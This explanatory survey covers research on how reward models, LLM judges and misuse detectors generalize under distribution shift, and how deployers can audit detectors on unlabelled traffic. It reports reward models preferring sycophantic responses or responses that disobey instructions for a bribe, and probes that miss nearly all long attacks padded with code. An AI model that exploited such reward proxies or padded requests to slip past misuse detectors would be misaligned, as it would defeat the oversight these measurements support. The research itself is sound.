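In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a broad early test of whether a reward model trained on instructions where people can check the responses would also judge responses well where people can't. Since nobody could grade such a test directly, they used stand-ins with known answers, such as training on easy problems and testing on hard ones.

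Each of the 69 shifts pairs a training dataset with a test dataset, and each example has an instruction, a good response and a bad one. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels.

Six of the eight categories were meant to be large changes in skill, difficulty, response quality, resemblance to internet text, language or encoding, and context (answering a history question versus writing one for an exam). The other two tested for specific faults. One covered human-like habits, such as flattering the user or disobeying an instruction in return for $100. The other covered misleading cues. In one case, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

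The researchers tuned their main model, LLaMA-30B, with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. After training on Python problems, it chose the better response to 84% of US history questions, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones. But models trained on these same subjects often failed the probing tests.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the more predictable response | Accuracy after training on similar examples |
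|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Python | Instructions to give a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| US history | Instructions to be unhelpful | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

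The last column shows that LLaMA could learn these distinctions from a few hundred suitable examples. Its original training had taught it to judge responses by something other than whether they follow the instruction.

### Which training methods transferred

Clymer and colleagues built the GENIES benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts and compared several ways of training a reward model. Four of these methods read the model's activations instead of changing its weights. Mass Mean Shift (MMS) applies the difference-of-averages probe that Marks and Tegmark used to detect truth to the 48 most informative attention heads. Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) is similar but uses whole hidden states. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) and Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) add a question about whether the response follows the instruction, and compare the activations after "Yes" and "No".

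The benchmark's score, differential elicitation, is

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S-Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is the method's accuracy on the test data, $Z$ is the accuracy of choosing the more predictable response, and $T$ is the accuracy after training on similar examples. For the Python model on instructions to give a wrong answer, it is (42.4 − 18.4)/95.2, or 25%. That looks like a success, although the model did worse than guessing, which would have scored 33%.

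The table below therefore compares each method with guessing on each of the 15 shifts. "Better" and "worse" mean a difference of more than 0.05 in DE.

| Method | Average DE | Better than guessing | About the same | Worse | Accuracy when trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 12% | 9 | 4 | 2 | 86% |
| LAT | 9% | 7 | 5 | 3 | 84% |
| CRA | 9% | 6 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| LoRA | 4% | 10 | 1 | 4 | 94% |
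| CCS | 4% | 5 | 10 | 0 | 53% |

A perfect method would average about 48%. Two simpler methods, prompt-tuning and putting worked examples in the prompt, scored −1% and 1%.

MMS has the highest average, but LoRA beat guessing on more shifts. Most of MMS's lead comes from the length test, where LoRA chose the shorter, wrong response almost every time and MMS was right about 60% of the time. In the shift-by-shift results, MMS leads by 6.5 points with this test and 2.5 without it. The researchers also picked the 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which put LoRA at a disadvantage. The averages therefore overstate the case for reading activations. CCS barely beat guessing even on the kind of data it was trained on, so its result is not evidence about transfer.

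### A proxy for following instructions

Clymer and colleagues noticed that the reward model's mistakes resembled those of a much simpler rule, choosing the response with the lower perplexity. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's accuracy. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. Difficulty does not explain the pattern, because training on similar examples brought accuracy close to 100% for almost every shift.

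Accuracy on ordinary requests makes it hard to tell whether a reward model has learned the intended rule or just prefers the more predictable response. An answer can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, so the right answer is usually more predictable. In the training data for the six categories of large change, the more predictable response was the right one 78% of the time. The two rules give different answers when an instruction asks for something unusual, such as a false statement or an unhelpful reply.

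The researchers doubted that perplexity itself was the proxy. If the reward model had learned to rely on perplexity in training, it should have done so most after training on data where perplexity worked best, but this relation was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When they trained on data in which the predictable response was usually wrong, the correlation with the rule disappeared but did not reverse. Perplexity also doesn't explain the pattern-puzzle results in the first table well.

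Their alternative was that fine-tuning most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. They had only weak evidence for this, though *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, in line with the base models' word probabilities. These differences remained when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data. Favouring certain values is not the same as obeying instructions, but the result shows that a reward model's judgments can come partly from its base model.

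### Rewritten inputs

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested newer reward models on a simpler kind of shift. They took pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which the best models scored at least 95%, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. All ten leading models they tested lost accuracy.

In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so a reward model could pick the right answer by its layout. Swapping the two layouts reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

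Some of the changes are more extreme than a user's rewording would be. One labels every line of the correct code "bad" and every line of the incorrect code "good", and others put a typo in 30% of words. Paraphrasing did less damage. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained lost 5 points when they paraphrased chat examples, compared with 15 points across all the changes. Translating prompts can also have a small effect, lowering accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3% in one experiment covered by the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

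To make reward models steadier, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response $y$ as $\tilde{y}$ and penalised any difference between the two rewards. With $s$ as the human score, training minimises the average of

$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2 + \alpha\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\bigr)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

| Type of example | Original inputs, standard training | Original inputs, with penalty | Altered inputs, standard training | Altered inputs, with penalty |
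|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The gains extended to changes unlike paraphrasing. The paper reports that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on difficult chat, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original inputs. On safety examples, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and changed inputs.

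### New prompts and precise constraints

Rewriting old examples does not change their subject matter. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased requests from real chatbot users. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Much of that drop could come from the format. A model that ranks the good response above any single bad one 93% of the time would rank it above all three bad ones only about 80% of the time, if its errors were independent. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy depends on having seen the prompts before.

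The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 98.4% at picking the response that addressed the question asked, but only 66.3% at picking the one that obeyed a precise constraint from IFBench, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 61.9% on constraints. Current reward models do use the instruction, since they can recognise an answer to a different question, but they are much less reliable when all the responses are on topic and only one meets the constraint.

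A high score on this benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model with reinforcement learning. Results were much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the Tulu model or had learned from different prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. But for best-of-N sampling, benchmark scores across 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

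### Language-model judges on new constraints and newer responses

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges and reward models on 842 instructions, including multi-turn conversations and system prompts. People checked whether each response met each constraint, except where a program could check it. All the responses to an instruction came from one model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model.

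The table shows how well each judge ranked the responses (Kendall's correlation) and how well it identified constraints that a response had met or broken (the last two columns). The constraint columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of correct verdicts with the share of cases found.

| Judge | Ranking | Constraints met | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
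| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.356 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The high scores for constraints met tell us little, because the responses met about 75% of the constraints and a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85. Llama-3.3-70B does no better. The weaker judges mainly miss violations, which is the error that matters most when a judge supplies the reward. Even a mediocre judge can evidently improve a model, since Peng and colleagues used one, QwQ-32B, to reward content and style.

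None of the dedicated reward models ranked responses with a correlation above 0.2. Without ties, a correlation of 0.2 would mean ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. Judges also did worse on constraints about style or situation, and when the responses were better. Models released since this test may do better, but the responses they have to judge are improving too.

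A judge can become less accurate as newer models produce the answers, even if the questions stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer ones. On competition mathematics, every judge lost accuracy, and retraining on newer answers helped. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions absent from their training, although these came from the same datasets. A change of task would probably reduce accuracy more.

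### Would more preference data fix it?

The strongest evidence that more preference data would help comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which assembled 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 80,000 pairs. In Malik and colleagues' results, it scored 42.5% on precise constraints, 24 points below its successor built on the same base model. The test has 160 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so sampling error is too small to explain the gain.

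The data are only part of the explanation, however. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B scored only 50.0% on the same constraints. When Malik and colleagues combined two preference collections, average scores rose for every base model, but accuracy on constraints stayed between 37% and 44%, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive responses as data and model size increased, but their agreement with subjective preferences showed no such trend.

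Clymer and colleagues' early experiments suggest that having the right training examples matters more than having many. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with ones from the test distribution completely changed the result. The length cue was harder to remove and persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. Developers can add such examples only after finding out which instructions the reward model gets wrong. None of the newer benchmarks repeats the 2023 tests with bribes and requests for wrong answers.

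## Checking a detector on live traffic

Developers can usually improve a detector once they know which requests it gets wrong, but live traffic arrives without labels. A deployer can count the requests the detector flags, but not how many it should have flagged. If requests that should be flagged are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate how many the detector misses. The traffic and the model can also change after the deployer tests the detector.

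Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much traffic changes. They sorted English prompts from WildChat by date, user group and location to form 192 pairings of training prompts with prompts from a later period or different users. For each pairing, they tuned one model on the original prompts and another on prompts from the new source. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to new prompts. The model tuned on the original prompts lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user groups differed.

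These are rates of losing to a better-informed competitor, and a losing response can still be acceptable. An assistant tuned on broader data would probably lose less often. The researchers also used MAUVE to measure how similar the prompts were. This score is near 0 for very different collections of text and near 1 for similar ones. It averaged 0.54 between time periods and 0.05 between locations. A deployer should therefore retest a detector when a service opens to new users, as well as at fixed intervals.

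### Identical traffic, different error rates

Suppose a service's detector flags every request that mentions hacking tools. In a labelled calibration set, it flags 180 of 1,000 requests. A month later, it flags 340 of 1,000.

Attackers may have discovered the service. Harmful requests would then make up 30% of the traffic instead of 10%, but each would be as likely to mention hacking tools as before, a change researchers call label shift. Alternatively, a university may have started a course on network security. More requests would then mention hacking tools, but each of those requests would be as likely to be harmful as before, a change called covariate shift.

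| Per 1,000 requests | Calibration set | New traffic, more attackers | New traffic, more students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 340 | 340 |
| Harmful requests among them | 90 | 270 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 820 | 660 | 660 |
| Harmful requests among them | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |

The false positive rate has doubled in one case and stayed the same in the other, but the deployer receives the same requests and scores in both. The deployer therefore cannot tell which case applies by collecting more unlabelled traffic.

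*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Even knowing the full distributions of the old labelled data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without an assumption that determines how they should be labelled. If two labellings are possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, so no single method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift.

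The text may not contain the information that determines the label. For example, a network's administrator and an intruder could ask the same question about scanning it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that methods which adjust only for observable differences do not correct for shifts in variables that a language model cannot capture from the text.

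### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy on new inputs from its confidence scores $s(x)$. It uses labelled old data to choose a threshold $t$ such that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate,

$$P_{\text{old}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr) = \text{error}_{\text{old}},$$

and then applies the same threshold to the new inputs:

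$$\widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr).$$

If a model answers 200 of 1,000 labelled questions incorrectly, $t$ is the confidence level that 200 of its answers fall below. If 350 of 1,000 new answers fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

ATC's estimate is exact when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold $t$ as right answers below it, and the method relies on this balance holding on the new inputs. If a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, the estimate is too high.

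For DistilBERT, a small text classifier, the average error of the estimate was 1.6 percentage points for Amazon reviews and 7.1 for online comments. For image classifiers, the estimates were much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. On one dataset of living things, the error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points. Of the conditions in these tests, unfamiliar subtypes are probably the closest to new instruction types.

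ATC is also poorly suited to misuse detectors because it estimates overall accuracy. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. ATC is more useful for tracking how often a model answers questions correctly, because errors are common there.

### Tests on language models

Early results with language models were poor. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested ATC on four LLaMA and OPT models without instruction tuning. On tasks where ATC had no labels, its accuracy estimates were off by 20 to 38 points on average. Simply using the model's average accuracy on the labelled tasks as the estimate gave a smaller error in all 12 settings.

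Fu and colleagues trained a small model to predict a language model's accuracy on a task from the whole distribution of its confidence scores. On average, the predictions were as accurate as estimates from labelling 40 examples of the new task. When errors are common, a deployer could label 40 examples instead and avoid the extra assumptions.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) got better results with newer models in *Entropy Sentinel*. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. ATC's median error was 8 points when it used the highest entropy at any token in the response as its score, and 20 points when it used the average token probability. These benchmarks resemble one another more than Fu's tasks do, which may explain part of the improvement.

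Their own method trains a small classifier on several summaries of the entropy. Its median error on the other benchmarks was 20 to 27 points with labels from one benchmark and 6 to 16 points with labels from four, depending on the language model. Training on one easy and one hard benchmark worked better than training on two of medium difficulty. When the researchers applied the method to categories of chat conversation, its estimates closely followed a language-model judge's scores for only four of the nine models.

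The classifier also could not always identify individual errors, even when its estimate for a whole benchmark was good. Random mistakes cancel out in an average, so a score can track a model's accuracy on a task but be nearly useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

Another approach uses several models and measures how often they agree. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fits a line that relates agreement on old data to agreement on new data, then uses the same line to predict accuracy. On questions about Reddit posts, the method's relative error was about 3.5%, compared with 19% for ATC. But the researchers had fine-tuned all the models for the task, and the method was unreliable without fine-tuning, so a deployer with one general chat model cannot easily use it.

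### What an audit costs

Labelling a random sample avoids assumptions about how the traffic has changed. If a detector's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of finding no misses among $n$ randomly sampled positives is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no misses among 300 positives puts the miss rate below about 1%. If one request in 1,000 is positive, a random sample must contain about 300,000 requests to include 300 positives. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 2,500 hours.

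Most detectors miss some positives, and a higher miss rate takes at least as much data to measure. Estimating a miss rate near 10% to within three points either way takes about 380 positives, or 380,000 random requests. The false positive rate takes far fewer requests to measure because nearly every request is a negative. With 1,000 negatives, a false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 points.

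The 1% bound applies to the mixture of requests in the sample. A separate bound for each of 20 instruction types would require 300 positives of every type, or about six million requests if the types were equally common. The traffic might change before the labelling was finished.

Writing test attacks is easier than finding real ones, but results on them may not apply to real attacks. Google's MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of about 231 long attacks, which would put its miss rate below 1.3% if they were a random sample of long attacks. But all of these attacks were short requests padded with code, so the probe could still miss other kinds of long attacks.

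A language model could label the sample, but its errors matter more when positives are rare. If it wrongly labels 1% of harmless requests as harmful, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, it produces about ten false positives for every harmful request. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares ways of correcting for a judge's errors when the share of positives changes. Some corrections assume that a given verdict is still as likely to be right as before, which is false after such a change.

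A standard alternative assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the detector in the example above served as the judge, the estimated share of harmful requests would be

$$\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=30\%.$$

That is correct if the new requests come from attackers, but the true share is 18% if they come from students. The correction also depends on an assumption about the shift.

### What targeted sampling saves

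Auditors can find more positives by concentrating on high-scoring requests. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector misses 100 of the harmful ones. An auditor divides the traffic by score and labels 10,000 requests as follows.

| Part of the traffic | Requests | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful requests expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
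| Flagged | 20,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 80 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.09 |

The auditor finds about 94 harmful requests, compared with 10 in a random sample of the same size. To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditor weights each one by the number of requests it represents: 10 if it was flagged, 20 if it was just below the threshold and 225 if it came from the rest.

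Most audits would find no harmful requests in the last group and estimate a miss rate of about 8%, close to the true 10%. About one in twelve would find one harmful request there, and their estimate would jump to 25%. Finding none in a sample of 4,000 is also consistent with up to about 670 harmful requests in that group, which would make the true miss rate about 46%. The sampling saves a lot of work on requests near the threshold but gives little information about those with very low scores.

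Leaving out the last group would make the estimate steadier but biased, because the auditor would never count the detector's most confident misses. Keyword searches can introduce a similar bias if they mainly find attacks the detector already catches. The problem is worst after a shift that lowers the scores of harmful requests, as happened when Google's averaging probes were run on long attacks. Choosing some requests with a differently built detector can uncover more misses, but the auditor still needs a random sample of the rest.

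### Test, calibrate and defer

Before deployment, developers can test a detector on whole instruction types and task types held out of its training data. A random split puts examples of the same type in both the training and test sets, so it can miss failures like those of Heo and colleagues' probe, whose rankings were fairly good on new tasks but barely better than chance on new instruction types. Developers should report the results for each held-out type separately, because an average can hide a type on which the ranking is reversed.

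The number of types limits what such a test can establish, however many prompts each type has. If a detector works on all 20 held-out types, it could still fail on up to 14% of types, by the same calculation as for misses. This bound assumes the 20 types are a random sample of what users will request, but developers usually choose types they can think of and check.

A deployer can also set separate thresholds for different segments of traffic, such as long prompts or requests in a particular language. If positives are rare, this may not require labels. A threshold that flags the top 5% of a segment's scores has a false positive rate of about 5%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. The miss rate remains unknown, though, and during a surge of attacks the extra high scores raise the threshold, so more attacks get through. Attackers may also be able to choose their segment, for example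 by padding a short request.

A probe fitted to one model's hidden states may not work well on the next version. To check, deployers can run a stored set of labelled requests through both versions. The inputs are the same, so any change in the detector's results beyond random variation comes from the model. But a stored set gradually becomes less like current traffic, and a deployer who uses a model through another company's service may not know when the model has changed.

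Recalibration with new labels can correct the threshold or the probability scale, but it cannot restore a ranking that the update has damaged. A correction can also fail on the next task. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method, like conformal prediction, loses its statistical guarantee when the data shift between calibration and testing. When the researchers moved one version of their method between mathematical domains, its confidence scores were less accurate than the model's uncorrected token probabilities.

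Deployers can send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) tests this kind of routing and finds that average token log-probability holds up much better than classifiers trained to predict success when the queries change. According to the paper, these classifiers learn which regions of the training data contain easy questions, and this knowledge doesn't transfer.

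The simpler score is not always reliable either. For GPT-OSS-20B, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.33 for average token probability on two mathematics benchmarks, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. The total probability of the response had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.79 on the same benchmarks. Response length may explain much of the difference, because the researchers cut responses off at 2,048 tokens and a truncated response would usually have no final answer.

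As in the Gemini cascade, deferral does not catch confident errors. It also produces labels only for uncertain cases, so a deployer who recalibrates on those labels alone would fit the detector to an unrepresentative sample. Labeling a small random sample of the cases that were not deferred, and including it in the recalibration, would reduce this bias.

### Narrowly tuned models still follow other instructions

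Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that tuning a model for a single job, as a deployer might do to avoid unfamiliar requests, doesn't reliably restrict what the model will do. They tuned two base models on one narrow task at a time, then gave them general requests. A language model compared their responses with those from the same base models tuned on 1,030 varied instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

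| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models tuned on poems or recipes could explain how US states got their names, though the recipe model put its answer in a list like those in its training data. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which answered almost every request with a chess game. The narrowly tuned models were clearly worse than the generally tuned ones, but they still attempted many tasks outside their training data.

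The ability to follow instructions probably comes mostly from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on responses alone, and these won about 43% of comparisons with instruction-tuned models. Three handwritten rules that adjusted the base Llama model's word probabilities raised its win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instruction data, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any.

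Hewitt and colleagues advise deployers to test a narrowly tuned model as they would a general-purpose chatbot, and the same advice applies to its detectors. A misuse detector fitted only to requests for recipes has not been tested on requests for code, which the recipe model may well respond to. The paper's experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to follow instructions outside their tuned task less often.

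### Measuring the reliability of agents

These checks matter more for agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, because their mistakes may take effect before anyone reviews them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, paraphrased the instructions, made some tools fail and had the agents rate their confidence afterwards.

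Their main measure of consistency scores each task as $1-4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averages over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

The agents became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Most handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely. The test probably understates that sensitivity because it compares only average accuracy before and after paraphrasing.

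Recent models' stated confidence was noticeably better calibrated. It also separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. On tasks like GAIA's, a deployer may therefore be able to estimate more accurately how often a new agent will fail, but not choose any better which tasks to defer.

The results also depend on the quality of the labels. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration scores considerably, because the wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident. Labelling errors in a deployer's audit would distort its results in a similar way.

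Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating such tests over time and requiring minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to full use. They also hope that developers will publish reliability results alongside accuracy. For a detector, a deployer should check the developer's system card for error rates at a fixed threshold on each kind of input, the number of positives behind each rate, and whether the developer held out whole types of input. Google's paper on misuse probes reports results separately for short, long and multi-turn attacks. On a test set with 1% long attacks and 99% short ones, the averaged linear probe's overall miss rate would have been 14.6%, and that figure alone would not have shown that the probe missed nearly every long attack.
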